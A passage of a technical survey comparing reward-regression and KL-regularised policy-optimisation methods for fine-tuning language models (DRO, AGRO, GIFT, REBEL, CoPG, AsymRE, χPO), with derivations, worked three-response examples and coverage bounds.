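*GIFT* (Wang, 2025) describes a simpler, earlier method, UNA, which drops V and fits β log(π_θ/π_ref) directly to the score. The result then depends on the reward model's zero point, which comparisons do not determine. Adding 10 to every score changes the policy that minimizes the loss. As the added constant grows, that policy approaches the sampling policy, because every response looks better than expected and training imitates the data. If all the scores are far too low, training lowers the probability of every response in the dataset and shifts it to text that nobody has scored.

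Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment (APA), which Zhu and colleagues proposed in 2023, makes a milder approximation. It subtracts a value network's estimate of the average reward to get an advantage A, treats the remaining normaliser as 1, and minimises, for each token,

(A − β log(π_θ/π_ref))²

up to a constant factor. The true normaliser is the average of exp(A/β) under the reference. When advantages average zero and are small compared with β, this is close to 1 + Var(A)/(2β²), so the approximation is good under a strong penalty and poor under a weak one. In the three-response example with uniform data the normaliser is 1.79 at β = 0.5 but 1.008 at β = 5.

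The table gives the policy that exactly minimises the squared loss for each of these fixed values of V, with β = 0.5. It treats each response as a single decision, so the middle row shows APA's approximation applied to whole responses, not a simulation of the token-level algorithm.

| Value used for V | Data uniform | Data mostly the worst response (0.1, 0.2, 0.7) |
|---|---|---|
| Zero, as in UNA | (0.428, 0.354, 0.218) | (0.216, 0.321, 0.464) |
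| Average score in the data | (0.620, 0.321, 0.059) | (0.422, 0.429, 0.149) |
| True soft value, 2.125 | (0.705, 0.260, 0.035) | (0.705, 0.260, 0.035) |

With a baseline of zero and poor data, the policy ranks the three responses in reverse order. Subtracting the average instead corrects most of the ranking error but still leaves the second-best response slightly ahead of the best. For the uniform data in the middle row, Richemond and colleagues' bound allows an error of up to 0.66 in any log-probability, and the largest actual error is 0.52.

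Holding V constant across prompts causes another kind of error unless every prompt has the same soft value. Suppose an easy prompt has a soft value of 3, a hard prompt has a soft value of 1, and the trainer uses 2 for both. At the start of training, a mediocre answer to the easy prompt that scores 2.5 gets a residual of +0.5 when it should get −0.5. A good answer to the hard prompt that scores 1.5 gets −0.5 when it should get +0.5, so both updates go in the wrong direction.

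Richemond and colleagues say that Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) assumes a constant normaliser. This is their interpretation, since KTO's loss comes from prospect theory, a psychological account of how people weigh gains and losses, and not from the equation for π\*. KTO trains on responses labelled simply as desirable or undesirable. Their own variant DRO-P has the same weakness. It drops the value network and minimises the variance of r − β log(π_θ/π_ref) over a batch of different prompts, which amounts to using one value for the whole batch. They found that DRO-P improved on the starting model but did worse than DRO-V.

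### Averaging over a group

With several responses to the same prompt, the value network becomes unnecessary. Define the penalised score of response i as

R_i = r(x,y_i) − β log(π_θ(y_i|x) / π_ref(y_i|x))

At π\* every R_i equals V\*(x). *RL-finetuning LLMs from on- and off-policy data with a single algorithm* (Tang, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) calls this generation consistency. We can check whether the R_i agree without knowing V\*(x), so the natural loss is their spread around the group mean R̄. Richemond and colleagues derive the same loss from DRO-V by replacing V with its best value for the given policy, which is the mean of R.

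This loss is the paired loss in another form. For n responses,

Σ_i (R_i − R̄)² = (1/n) Σ_{i<j} (R_i − R_j)²

and R_i − R_j is exactly Δr − h, the score gap minus the implied reward gap. For two responses, the group loss is half the paired squared loss. For larger groups, it is the sum of the paired losses over all pairs, divided by n. With all three example responses in the group and the policy at the reference, the deviations from the mean are 0.667, 0.167 and −0.833, and their squares sum to 1.167. The three paired losses are 0.25, 1 and 2.25, which sum to 3.5, or 1.167 after dividing by 3. (When Richemond and colleagues write the variance loss for two samples, they print a factor of 1/2 that should be 1/4. The minimiser is unaffected.)

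Tang and colleagues turn the group loss into an algorithm they call Any-Generation Reward Optimization (AGRO). Its gradient estimate is

−(β/n) Σ_i (R_i − R̄_{−i}) ∇log π_θ(y_i|x)

where R̄_{−i} is the mean of the other n − 1 penalised scores. Since R_i − R̄_{−i} is n/(n − 1) times R_i − R̄, leaving one response out only rescales the update. On fresh samples this is RLOO with the KL penalty inside the reward.

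Tang and colleagues describe the subtracted mean as a way to reduce variance and omit it from their formula for the off-policy gradient. Treating the mean this way is correct only on fresh samples, for the same reason that DRO-V's value function is more than a baseline. Their lemma is therefore wrong in general, but their algorithm still follows the right gradient because the estimate above includes the mean.

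The mean must include the implied rewards as well as the scores. Tang and colleagues compared AGRO with an ordinary policy gradient that subtracts the mean score and adds a KL penalty, on a small problem with samples from the reference policy. Only AGRO converged to π\*. In the three-response example with uniform data, the policy gradient fails because the scores push down the logit of response 3 with a constant strength of 0.278, while the KL penalty pulls it back with a strength that never exceeds 0.184. That pull is proportional to the response's current probability, so it fades as the response becomes rare. The policy drives response 3 towards zero and ends near (0.68, 0.32, 0), while π\* keeps 3.5% on response 3. AGRO's squared penalty averages over the data rather than the policy, so its pull grows as the log-ratio becomes more negative.

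Tang and colleagues also derive a different update for fresh samples. When the current policy writes the responses, changing the policy changes which responses enter the variance, and differentiating through this adds a second term:

½ E[(R − R̄)² ∇log π_θ(y|x)]

Minimising the loss then lowers the probability of any response whose penalised score is far from the mean, including those far above it. The full loss still has π\* as its only global minimum, but gradient steps can initially go in the wrong direction. For example, suppose the model answers a prompt correctly 30% of the time, the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and β = 0.001, the value in Tang and colleagues' main on-policy runs. At the start, the ordinary term raises the log-odds of success with strength 0.00021, while the extra term lowers them with strength 0.042, since the scores would also agree if the model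 always failed. Tang and colleagues argue that the two terms are of similar size because the residuals shrink with β, but that is true only near the optimum. The full update still learned faster in their experiments, so the problem evidently did not dominate across their prompts.

Wang's Group-relative Implicit Fine-Tuning (GIFT) standardises both the scores and the log-ratios log(π_θ/π_ref) within each group, subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation. GRPO does this to the scores only. The loss is the average of (A − Â)², where A is the standardised score and Â the standardised log-ratio. Subtracting the mean removes log Z(x), and dividing by the standard deviation removes β, so there is no penalty strength to tune.

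But removing β from the loss also removes the information about how far to move. Wang proves that the loss is zero whenever the policy is proportional to π_ref exp(r/β(x)), for any positive β(x), which can differ between prompts. In the example, (0.547, 0.332, 0.122), (0.705, 0.260, 0.035) and (0.879, 0.119, 0.002) all have zero loss, with β equal to 1, 0.5 and 0.25. Wang gives the formula

β(x) = standard deviation of the scores / standard deviation of the log-ratios

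and describes this as a penalty that adapts to the prompt. The formula measures β(x) after training has ended, because the denominator depends on the final policy. It does not predict which β(x) training will reach.

If we could adjust each of the three probabilities freely, and the first step changed each log-probability in proportion to its standardised score, the log-ratios would be proportional to the scores. The loss would then be zero, whatever the size of the step. A real network trained on small random groups does not fit the scores this exactly, so training keeps changing it. Even so, the learning rate and the length of training help determine how far the policy ends up from the reference, much as the number of rounds does in REBEL.

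Because standardising divides by the standard deviation, the trainer discards any group whose scores are all equal, although the paired loss could still learn from the tie. At the first step the policy equals the reference, so the log-ratios also have a standard deviation of zero, and the implementation must avoid dividing by it. GIFT's gradient, which includes an extra term like that of on-policy AGRO, multiplies ∇log π_θ by 2(A − Â)/σ − (A − Â)², where σ is the standard deviation of the log-ratios. This weight becomes negative when A − Â exceeds 2/σ, so once the log-ratios are widely spread, the update can lower the probability of a response when it should raise it substantially.

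### Measuring it before training

The soft value depends only on the reference policy and the rewards, neither of which changes if the reference is fixed. A trainer can therefore estimate it once for each prompt. The method called A\*-PO, from *Accelerating RL for LLM Reasoning with Optimal Advantage Regression* (2025), samples N responses from the reference policy and computes

V̂(x) = β log( (1/N) Σ_i exp(r(x,y_i)/β) )

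It then trains with the squared loss (r − V̂ − β log(π_θ/π_ref))² on a single fresh response per prompt. Training needs no value network or group of responses, but the N reference responses must still be generated and scored.

The estimate is poor when β is small and good responses are rare, because the exponential gives almost all the weight to the best responses. For example, if the reference answers a prompt correctly 1% of the time, and rewards are 1 for correct answers and 0 otherwise, the true soft value at β = 0.1 is 0.54. With eight samples, there is a 92% chance that none is correct, which makes the estimate 0. If exactly one is correct, the estimate is 0.79, and no possible outcome is close to 0.54. At β = 1, the true value is 0.017 and the same two outcomes give 0 and 0.19, so the error is much smaller.

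An error in V̂ matters less when the responses are fresh, because V̂ is only a baseline and the error adds noise without changing the average direction. If the responses come from another source, the error changes the solution, as in the table above. The same estimate can therefore be adequate for A\*-PO but harmful in a method that trains on stored data.

### From responses to tokens

So far a response has been a single choice, but a language model makes it one token at a time. We can define a soft value at every point along the way. For a response whose first t tokens are already written, let

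Q_t = β log E[exp(r/β)], averaging over the ways the reference policy would finish the response

Before the first token, Q_0 is the soft value of the prompt. After the last token, nothing remains to average, so Q_T = r. The optimal policy's token probabilities come from the change in Q:

β log(π\*(a_t) / π_ref(a_t)) = Q_t − Q_{t−1}

where a_t is the token at position t and both probabilities are conditional on the prompt and earlier tokens. A token gets more probability than the reference gives it exactly when writing it raises the soft value.

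Suppose the three example responses consist of the tokens A C, A D and B, in that order. The uniform reference over responses then gives A a probability of 2/3 as the first token, and gives C and D a probability of 1/2 each after A.

| Token | Q before | Q after | Change | Reference probability | Optimal probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.125 | 2.310 | 0.185 | 0.667 | 0.965 |
| C, after A | 2.310 | 2.500 | 0.190 | 0.500 | 0.731 |
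| D, after A | 2.310 | 2.000 | −0.310 | 0.500 | 0.269 |
| B | 2.125 | 1.000 | −1.125 | 0.333 | 0.035 |

The changes for A and C add up to 0.375, the implied reward of response 1. Over any stretch of tokens, the intermediate values cancel in the same way, so β times the sum of the token log-ratios equals the soft value at the end of the stretch minus the soft value at its start. This equation, called path consistency, holds for any text, whatever its source, so it suits off-policy training. In path consistency learning, which Nachum and colleagues introduced in 2017, one network predicts the values and another provides the policy. The loss is the squared difference between the two sides of the equation, computed on stretches of the sampled sequences. The sum also includes any rewards received within a stretch.

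Cohen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Policy Optimization*, remove the separate value network by building the values out of the policy:

Q_t^θ = Q̂_0 + β Σ_{s≤t} log(π_θ(a_s) / π_ref(a_s))

Here Q̂_0 is an estimate of the prompt's soft value, computed once before training from reference-policy samples, as in A\*-PO. Cohen and colleagues call this way of writing the values the cumulative parameterisation. Path consistency holds by definition, because the difference between two of these values is the sum of the terms between them.

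A value function must also satisfy a Bellman equation, which relates the value now to the values after each possible next token. In the soft version, Q_t must equal β log Σ_a π_ref(a) exp(Q_{t+1}(a)/β), where the sum runs over the vocabulary. Substituting the parameterisation gives

β log Σ_a π_ref(a) exp(Q_{t+1}^θ(a)/β) = Q_t^θ + β log Σ_a π_ref(a) · π_θ(a)/π_ref(a) = Q_t^θ + β log Σ_a π_θ(a) = Q_t^θ

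The last step uses only the fact that next-token probabilities sum to 1. Any policy, trained or not, therefore satisfies every intermediate equation exactly, so a loss on those equations would always be zero.

What can still be wrong is the end, where Q_T^θ should equal the actual reward. If the policy in the example is still the reference, Q^θ is 2.125 at every position, including after the last token. Response 1 earned 2.5, so its final error is 0.375, while its intermediate errors are all zero. Conversely, if Q_T^θ equals r for every possible response, the Bellman equation fixes the values one token earlier, then two tokens earlier, and so on back to the prompt. Cohen and colleagues use this backward induction to prove that correct final values are enough for the whole value function, and therefore the policy, to be optimal. The remaining loss is

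(r − Q̂_0 − β log(π_θ(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)))²

which is DRO-V's loss with a measured value in place of a learned one. The argument assumes that the whole reward arrives with the last token. A reward partway through would need its own equation at the token where it arrives.

A loss at the last token is enough to train every token, because the final value is a sum over the whole response and its gradient reaches each token with the same coefficient. The update from one sample of A C therefore doesn't separate A's contribution from C's. That takes other samples, such as A D, which lowers both A and D, or B, which lowers B and so makes A more likely as the first token. If few responses in the data share an opening, there is little direct evidence about which token mattered.

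Cohen and colleagues therefore keep some intermediate losses as options. In one, they move the terms for tokens after position t to the target's side of the equation and treat them as constants. The residual is the same as at the end of the response, but its gradient reaches only the tokens up to t. In another, they estimate the value of a partial response by sampling completions and fit Q_t^θ to that estimate at selected tokens, which does add new information. They report that this improved their results.

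Soft Policy Optimization also relies on a value measured in advance, Q̂_0. The proof that the policy is optimal requires Q̂_0 to be exact, and the method is designed to train on old responses or responses from other sources, where an error in Q̂_0 changes the solution. In the paper's setting, r is 0 for a program that passes its tests and −1 for one that fails, so for a small β the target is close to the reference policy restricted to correct programs. If Q̂_0 is too low, failures look better than they should, and training discourages them less.

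Summing over tokens also makes the scale of β depend on response length. Tang and colleagues note that the gradient of the squared penalty grows in proportion to the number of tokens, and recommend β of order 1/T for responses of T tokens. They also suggest reducing noise by leaving the log-ratios of earlier tokens out of each token's gradient. This doesn't change the average update on fresh samples, where those terms average zero, but it generally does on samples from another policy, where they usually don't.

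*Trajectory Bellman Residual Minimization* (2025) gets the prompt's value from the policy network itself. Adding the same constant to all the logits at a position leaves the token probabilities unchanged, so the overall level of the logits is free to carry other information. The method, TBRM, reads β times each logit as a value for choosing that token, so that the value of the position is β log Σ_a exp(logit(a)). Adding up the Bellman errors along a response cancels every intermediate value and leaves

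(V_θ(x) + β log(π_θ(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) − r)²

where V_θ(x) comes from the logits for the first token. This is path consistency over the complete response, and again DRO-V's loss, with the value network folded into the policy. It needs only one response per prompt and no preliminary sampling. Richemond and colleagues tried taking DRO-V's value from the policy's logits and did better with two separate networks. Their data were fixed, though, and on fresh samples an inaccurate value does much less damage.

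### Conversations of several turns

In a conversation, the model writes only its own turns, but the reward may depend on how the whole exchange ends, such as whether a pupil solves the problem in a tutoring session. Path consistency along the entire conversation then fails even for the optimal policy, because a helpful reply from the user can raise the final reward without the model having written anything better. Fitting the sum of the model's log-ratios to the final reward would credit the model's responses for chance differences in the user's replies.

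REFUEL, which *Regressing the Relative Future* (ICLR 2025) introduced, applies the paired loss at one turn at a time. The trainer picks a turn, takes the conversation up to that point as the history x, and samples two responses y and y′ to it from the current policy π_t. It continues each branch to the end, with the current policy writing the model's later turns and a simulated user replying, and scores the two outcomes as G and G′. The loss is

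(G − G′ − β [log(π_θ(y|x) / π_t(y|x)) − log(π_θ(y′|x) / π_t(y′|x))])²

This is REBEL's loss with each branch's future reward in place of an immediate score. The two responses share a history, so the normaliser cancels as before. Later turns affect the target but not the log-ratios, and the policy is trained only on the response at the chosen turn.

Squared error averages over the randomness in the user's replies. Suppose y leads to a final reward of 3 or 1 with equal chance, depending on the user's next message, and y′ always leads to 1.5. A single pair gives a target of either 1.5 or −0.5. Over many pairs, the best fit is the mean target, 0.5, which is the true difference in expected reward. A single pair gives only a noisy estimate of this difference, so long conversations with unpredictable users need many branches, each of which requires generating a full continuation.

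The target is also calculated as if the current policy will generate the later turns. A response that sets up a clever follow-up gets no credit for it if the current policy never writes that follow-up. Once training on later turns has made the follow-up likely, new samples can reflect the earlier response's value. REFUEL therefore has to collect new conversations in every round, whereas DRO-V can train on a fixed log.

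## Proofs: when samples from another policy suffice

An importance ratio corrects the average update when the data contain responses in the wrong proportions. Reward fitting doesn't need this correction because the update from each response is zero at the optimum, regardless of the proportions.

In policy-gradient form, each response contributes (R(y) − b) ∇log π_θ(y|x), where R(y) is the penalised score (the reward minus the implied reward) and b is a baseline. At π\*, the penalised score equals the soft value for every response. In the three-response example, the scores are 2.5 − 0.375, 2.0 + 0.125 and 1.0 + 1.125, which all equal 2.125. With a baseline of 2.125, every sample therefore contributes zero gradient, regardless of which policy generated it.

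The mean penalised score in the data is always the right baseline at π\*, because every response has the same penalised score there and the mean is therefore the same under any sampling policy. Another common baseline, the policy's expected reward, is wrong at π\*. It equals 0.705 × 2.5 + 0.260 × 2 + 0.035 × 1, or about 2.318, which leaves every response with a weight of −0.19. Fresh samples from π\* would still give an average update of zero. But if the responses appear in the data with frequencies (0.075, 0.125, 0.8), the average step changes the logits in proportion to (+0.12, +0.03, −0.15). Training then moves the policy away from the optimum and suppresses response 3 too much, only because that response is common in the data.

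The 0.19 is the expected KL penalty at π\*, which this baseline omits. A value network that correctly predicted the penalised reward would output 2.125 at π\* and would not shift the optimum.

### CoPG's theorem and a three-armed test

The argument so far shows that π\* is a resting point, but there could be others. Flet-Berliac and colleagues rule them out for CoPG. Maximising their objective is the same as minimising the squared residual (Δr − h)². Since π\* makes every residual zero, any other maximiser π̃ must do so too. For any two responses, this gives

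π\*(y′|x) / π̃(y′|x) = π\*(y|x) / π̃(y|x)

so the ratio of the two policies is the same for every response. Both sets of probabilities sum to 1, so that ratio is 1 and the policies are identical.

The theorem requires the reference and the two sources of responses to have the same support, meaning that they give positive probability to exactly the same responses. If a source could produce a response that the reference never produces, the implied reward would involve dividing by zero. If the reference can produce a response that never comes from the sources, the data don't determine its probability. Suppose response 1 never appears in the example's data. Comparing responses 2 and 3 fixes the ratio of their probabilities at e² to 1, but (0.705, 0.260, 0.035) and (0.01, 0.872, 0.118) both satisfy this and have zero loss. Any finite dataset of text has this gap because it contains almost none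 of the possible responses, so the theorem describes the limit of unlimited data.

Flet-Berliac and colleagues tested the theorem on the three-response problem, a bandit problem in which the learner makes one choice and receives one reward. They drew 10,000 pairs, with one response from the distribution (0.1, 0.2, 0.7) and the other from (0.05, 0.05, 0.9), so most responses from both were the worst one. They trained CoPG, IPO and two naive policy gradients, which treated the stored pairs as if the current policy had sampled them. They sampled IPO's preference labels from the Bradley–Terry model. They measured regret, which is how far a policy's penalised objective falls below the maximum. The uniform starting policy has a regret of 0.29.

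In their runs CoPG reached zero regret. The policy gradient without a baseline became worse than the starting policy, while IPO and the policy gradient with the expected-reward baseline settled on biased solutions. We can calculate where each method's average update vanishes from the two distributions:

| Method | Resting point | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| Policy gradient, no baseline | (0.194, 0.250, 0.556) | 0.64 |
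| Policy gradient, expected-reward baseline | (0.811, 0.168, 0.021) | 0.015 |
| IPO, β = 0.5 | (0.424, 0.353, 0.223) | 0.15 |
| CoPG | (0.705, 0.260, 0.035) | 0 |

The expected-reward baseline removes nearly all the damage in this small problem, so its failure is mainly of theoretical importance. Most of IPO's regret comes from the choice of β. IPO fits preference probabilities, which span a narrower range than the rewards, so the same β keeps the policy closer to the reference. With β = 0.1, IPO would end at about (0.695, 0.277, 0.028), with a regret below 0.001. The experiment shows that IPO has a different optimum at a given β, but it is weak evidence that preferences are a poor substitute for rewards.

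### Two routes to a consistent update

Could some other combination of weights and baselines also work? Cao, Yuan and Xie (2026), in *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient*, answer this for updates of the form

E[ω(y) A(y) ∇log π_θ(y|x)], with y drawn from μ

where ω(y) is any weight on the whole response and A(y) is the reward minus a baseline, with or without the KL penalty inside the reward. They call an update consistent if the optimal policy is a stationary point, so that training which reaches it stays there.

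Their proof begins by showing that the average update is zero at π\* only if

μ(y|x) ω(y) A(y) = m · π\*(y|x)

for every response, with the same number m throughout. Without a KL penalty, the optimal policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring responses. Every other response has π\* = 0, so wherever its advantage A is not zero, its weight ω must be. Among the best responses A is constant, so ω must be proportional to π\*/μ, which is the importance ratio of the whole response.

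With the penalty, A equals V\* − b for every response. If this difference is zero, the equation holds with m = 0 and any weights. Otherwise, ω must again be proportional to π\*/μ. So a consistent update needs either whole-response importance ratios or a KL penalty with a baseline that equals the soft value at the optimum. The variance of whole-response ratios makes them useless for long text, so long text requires the KL penalty with this baseline.

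Setting β to zero removes the second route, and no choice of baseline restores it. With the penalty and the right baseline, a developer can cap or distort response weights without moving the optimum, because those weights multiply zero at the optimum. The result does not cover PPO's token ratios, since PPO weights each token separately and Cao and colleagues consider only weights on whole responses.

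Consistency is a weaker property than having an unbiased gradient. With whole-response importance ratios, the average update equals the true gradient of the objective at every policy. With the penalty and the data mean, the average update equals the true gradient at π\* but can differ from it elsewhere. In the example, starting from the uniform policy with data frequencies (0.1, 0.2, 0.7), the true gradient on the logits is (+0.222, +0.056, −0.278). The off-policy update, calculated earlier, is (+0.115, +0.130, −0.245), which raises the second-best response more than the best one. A small step along the off-policy update can even lower the objective, as it does when the policy is (0.01, 0.10, 0.89) and the data frequencies are (0.89, 0.10, 0.01). Although the objective need not rise at every step, training still reaches the right policy when every probability can vary freely, because the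 update is the gradient of the group loss, whose only minimum is π\*.

The penalised scores are also equal only if the model's own tokens determine everything that follows. Cao and colleagues point out that with random transitions the equality holds only on average over what happens next, and π\* is generally no longer stationary. This excludes conversations with an unpredictable user, unless the method treats each turn separately, as REFUEL does.

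### What an imperfect fit costs

The results above concern exact optima. A real training run fits the scores approximately, on a finite sample, and the error may be larger on responses outside that sample. Gao and colleagues bound the resulting loss for REBEL. Take any comparison policy π_c, such as the best policy one could hope for. With a suitable β, at least one of the policies π̂ from T rounds satisfies

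E[r under π_c] − E[r under π̂] ≤ O( √(1/T) + √(C ε) )

The left side is the difference in expected score, with no KL penalty.

The first term on the right comes from stopping after T rounds, and halving it takes four times as many rounds. If every regression were exact everywhere, REBEL would be mirror descent, a classical method, and the shortfall would shrink at least as fast as 1/T. In the three-response example, the shortfall against always giving response 1 starts at 0.667 and falls to 0.182, 0.063 and 0.024 after one, two and three exact rounds.

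The regression error is the average of (Δr − h)² over new pairs from the same sources as the training pairs. Gao and colleagues assume it stays below ε in every round. In their simplest case, where the rewards and the log-probabilities are linear in d known features (up to the normaliser), ε shrinks roughly as d divided by the number of pairs. No such formula is available for a large network, but a trainer can measure the error on held-out pairs.

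The coverage coefficient C is the largest value of π_c(y|x)/μ(y|x) over all prompts and responses. The mean squared error under π_c can be up to C times the error measured on data from μ, because each response's error is weighted by how often the policy produces it. If π_c produces a response seven times as often as μ does, a mistake on that response counts seven times as much.

For long text the maximum is very large. If π_c makes each token of one 100-token response 10% more probable than μ does, C is at least 1.1^100, about 13,800, and the bound multiplies the typical regression error by √C, which is at least 117. The bound therefore shows what the result depends on, but it isn't useful for predicting a language model's performance. It also doesn't identify which of the T policies is the good one, so the trainer still has to evaluate them.

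By default, REBEL samples one response in each pair from the current policy π_t. The shortfall compares responses from π_c with responses from π_t, so the regression must be accurate on both. Fresh samples cover π_t automatically, but μ, the source of the other response, has to cover π_c. If another distribution ν replaces π_t as a source, the bound gains another coefficient, the largest ratio of π_t to ν. Gao and colleagues note that an earlier method covered both policies by sampling actions uniformly, which makes the guarantee depend on the number of possible responses.

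The variant that pairs the best of five samples with the worst of five illustrates this trade-off. Suppose π_t is uniform over the three example responses and π_c always gives response 1. Best-of-five sampling returns response 1 with probability 0.87, so C falls from 3 to 1.15. But worst-of-five sampling returns it only when all five samples are response 1, which has probability 1/243, so the extra coefficient is 81. Gao and colleagues correctly say that the worst-of-five source still covers π_t, but the bound becomes much weaker. They use worst-of-five sampling because it widens the reward gaps, which they found helpful in practice.

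### Natural policy gradient

An ordinary gradient step limits how far the parameters move, but the same change in parameters can barely affect the policy in one direction and transform it in another. The natural policy gradient, which dates from 2001, measures the step by the change in the policy's probabilities instead. It multiplies the gradient by the inverse of the Fisher information matrix F, the average of ∇log π (∇log π)ᵀ over sampled responses:

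θ_{t+1} = θ_t + (1/β) F⁻¹ E[A(x,y) ∇log π_θ(y|x)]

Gao and colleagues prove that one natural-gradient step exactly solves a linearised version of REBEL's regression. Near the current parameters θ_t, the log-ratio log(π_θ/π_t) is approximately ∇log π · (θ − θ_t), so fitting reward differences becomes linear least squares. The solution contains the inverse of the inputs' second-moment matrix (or a pseudo-inverse if the matrix is singular). Here the inputs are differences between the log-probability gradients of two responses, and their second-moment matrix is twice the Fisher matrix F, averaged over the two sources of responses.

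This explains why the regression may control the policy better than PPO's clipping does. The fit determines how far each response's log-probability should move, in proportion to its reward. PPO derives from the same idea but applies one clipping range to every sample. Computing the natural gradient directly is impractical, since the Fisher matrix of an 8-billion-parameter model has 6.4 × 10^19 entries. REBEL avoids forming the matrix by taking ordinary gradient steps on the regression loss. Its connection to the natural gradient therefore depends on solving each round's regression well, and the guarantee does not apply if too few steps per batch leave the regression poorly solved.

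### Covering every policy or one good policy

REBEL's bound requires μ to cover only the policy one wants to match, because each round draws new samples from the policy being trained. A fixed dataset doesn't supply these samples, so the fit is not checked on the responses the policy produces as it changes.

Suppose the data in the example contain only responses 1 and 2. They cover the policy (0.731, 0.269, 0), which has an expected reward of 2.37. But the loss constrains only the ratio between the two responses' probabilities. The policy (0.007, 0.003, 0.990) has nearly the right ratio and almost no loss, but its expected reward is about 1.01. To exclude such a result without changing the loss, the data must cover every policy that training might produce.

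This requirement is all-policy coverage, and it appears in the finite-data bound that Cao and colleagues prove for the group loss. With n prompts and several responses to each, the shortfall in the penalised objective is at most of order

(H + B) √( (1 + C_all) log(|Π|/ζ) / n )

Here H + B bounds the size of the penalised scores, |Π| is the number of policies the network could represent, and ζ is the probability that the bound fails. C_all measures the mismatch between the data and the worst-covered policy in Π. It uses the χ² divergence, which is the average of π/μ over π's own responses, minus 1. This average is less strict than REBEL's maximum. No dataset covers every policy a language model can represent, though, because those policies can write almost anything.

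Under single-policy coverage, the data need to cover only one good policy, and training is guaranteed to do nearly as well as that policy. Offline reinforcement learning usually achieves this through pessimism, which means treating responses as bad when the data provide little information about them. The KL penalty also discourages such responses, but weakly. In *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) argue that it is too weak to prevent overoptimisation. They cite results showing that the performance of PPO and DPO depends on all-policy coverage even when the data cover the best policy well.

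### Pessimism from a lower baseline

Arnal and colleagues introduced Asymmetric REINFORCE (AsymRE) in 2025. It lowers the baseline by a constant δ, which reinforces good responses more strongly and discourages bad ones less. They reasoned that a model learns more from another policy's successes than from its failures. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) describes the change as adding imitation of an older policy's responses. Arnal and colleagues mainly studied rewards without a KL penalty. Cao and colleagues add the penalty, which their proof needs, and the update becomes the group-loss update plus δ times the ordinary supervised training update on the data.

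In the example without response 3, the imitation term lowers that response's logit at every step, whatever the size of δ, so the bad policy (0.007, 0.003, 0.990) is no longer a resting point. This pessimism protects against unseen bad responses, but it would also suppress the best response if that were the one missing.

Setting the average AsymRE update to zero shows how this changes the optimum when every probability can vary freely:

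r(x,y) = β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + δ · π(y|x)/μ(y|x) + constant

The new middle term is proportional to the ratio of the policy's probability for a response to μ's. At a ratio of 100 the term is 100δ, while the logarithm of 100 is 4.6. The sampling policy μ therefore affects the policy that training reaches again, even with full coverage. With sampling frequencies (0.1, 0.2, 0.7) and δ = 0.1, training ends at about (0.535, 0.389, 0.076) instead of (0.705, 0.260, 0.035).

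Cao and colleagues limit this bias by shrinking δ as the data grow. With four responses per prompt and 10,000 prompts, their formula gives δ = 0.00375. Their bound then depends only on how well the data cover the comparison policy, and it still falls as 1/√n. The proof treats training as a game in which the policy maximises its score under the least favourable reward function consistent with the data.

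Solving that game requires a strong assumption about the network. For any two policies it can represent, it must also be able to represent their weighted geometric mean over complete responses, rescaled to sum to 1. A language model generates one token at a time, so its next-token probabilities would have to account for how much probability both policies give to every possible continuation, and nothing in the architecture ensures this. Huang and colleagues call a similar convexity condition unrealistic for language models, and prove that without such a condition, DPO with an added supervised loss fails to achieve single-policy coverage. Their counterexample uses DPO's logistic loss, so it doesn't refute the AsymRE theorem, but it is a good reason to doubt that the theorem's guarantee applies to language models.

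### χPO: pessimism in the link function

Huang and colleagues build pessimism into the formula for the implied reward. Their method, χPO, is DPO with log z replaced by z + log z, where z = π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x). They also clip the resulting difference between the two responses to between −2R_max and 2R_max, where R_max is the largest possible reward. The change corresponds to adding a χ² penalty to the KL penalty. Its optimum satisfies

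r(x,y) = β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β · π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) + constant

This is AsymRE's condition with δ = β and the reference as the sampling policy. The two methods therefore have the same optimum, given unlimited data and a fully flexible policy. In the three-response example at β = 0.5, that optimum is (0.544, 0.354, 0.102).

The extra term limits how far the policy can move from the reference. For rewards between 0 and R_max, the KL penalty alone allows a probability ratio of up to about exp(R_max/β), while χPO's optimum keeps the ratio to around 1 + R_max/β. With R_max = 1 and β = 0.05, these bounds are about 485 million and 21.

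For n labelled comparisons between responses from the reference policy, Huang and colleagues prove a shortfall of order

V_max · exp(2R_max) · √( C log(|Π|/ζ) / n )

where V_max bounds the differences in implied reward and C is the average of π_c/π_ref over the comparison policy's responses. They don't need the geometric-mean assumption, only that the network can represent χPO's optimum. The exponential factor is about 7 for R_max = 1 but 22,000 for R_max = 5. When one response is much better than another, annotators almost always choose it, and their labels reveal little about the size of the gap. The best β also depends on C, which a developer doesn't know. Choosing β without it replaces √C with C.

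They also construct a problem in which DPO's shortfall shrinks only as 1/log n, even with the best β, while χPO's shrinks as 1/√n. Halving the shortfall left after 1,000 comparisons would take a total of about a million comparisons with DPO and about 4,000 with χPO.

A small experiment on summarising Reddit posts compared χPO with DPO over three seeds. With β = 0.05 and one pass over the data, the average win rate was 56.5% for χPO and 55.8% for DPO, a difference well within the standard errors. With β = 0.005 and four passes, it was 51.6% for χPO and 0.5% for DPO. χPO was far more tolerant of a weak penalty and long training, but the results don't show that it beats a well-tuned DPO. The same β also restrains χPO more strongly, so comparing the methods at equal β favours χPO when β is too small for DPO.

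### Errors in the scores

In the theorems for CoPG, REBEL and the group loss, the score r is the quantity to maximise. Suppose the reward model mistakenly gives response 3 a score of 3 instead of 1. The fitted optimum at β = 0.5 becomes (0.245, 0.090, 0.665). With all three responses covered, CoPG would reach this optimum exactly and every residual would be zero, but the policy's true expected reward would be 1.46, compared with 1.83 for the untrained reference. Collecting more responses and scoring them with the same reward model would not help.

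Flet-Berliac and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes a reliable reward model, that such a model is often unavailable in practice, and that the method has no protection beyond the KL penalty. AsymRE's pessimism keeps the policy near the responses it trained on. This helps only if the reward model is accurate on those responses, but it may have been trained on comparisons of quite different text.

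χPO's theorem covers one kind of reward error. It starts from human comparisons, so its bound includes the error from having only a limited number of them. But it assumes that the Bradley–Terry model describes how people choose and that their choices reflect the reward the developer cares about. If annotators systematically prefer long or flattering answers, the theorem guarantees good performance on that preference. Huang and colleagues also consider preferences that no single reward can describe, such as cycles in which people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. For these they prove that no algorithm can achieve a guarantee based on single-policy coverage.

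## Experiments on fixed datasets

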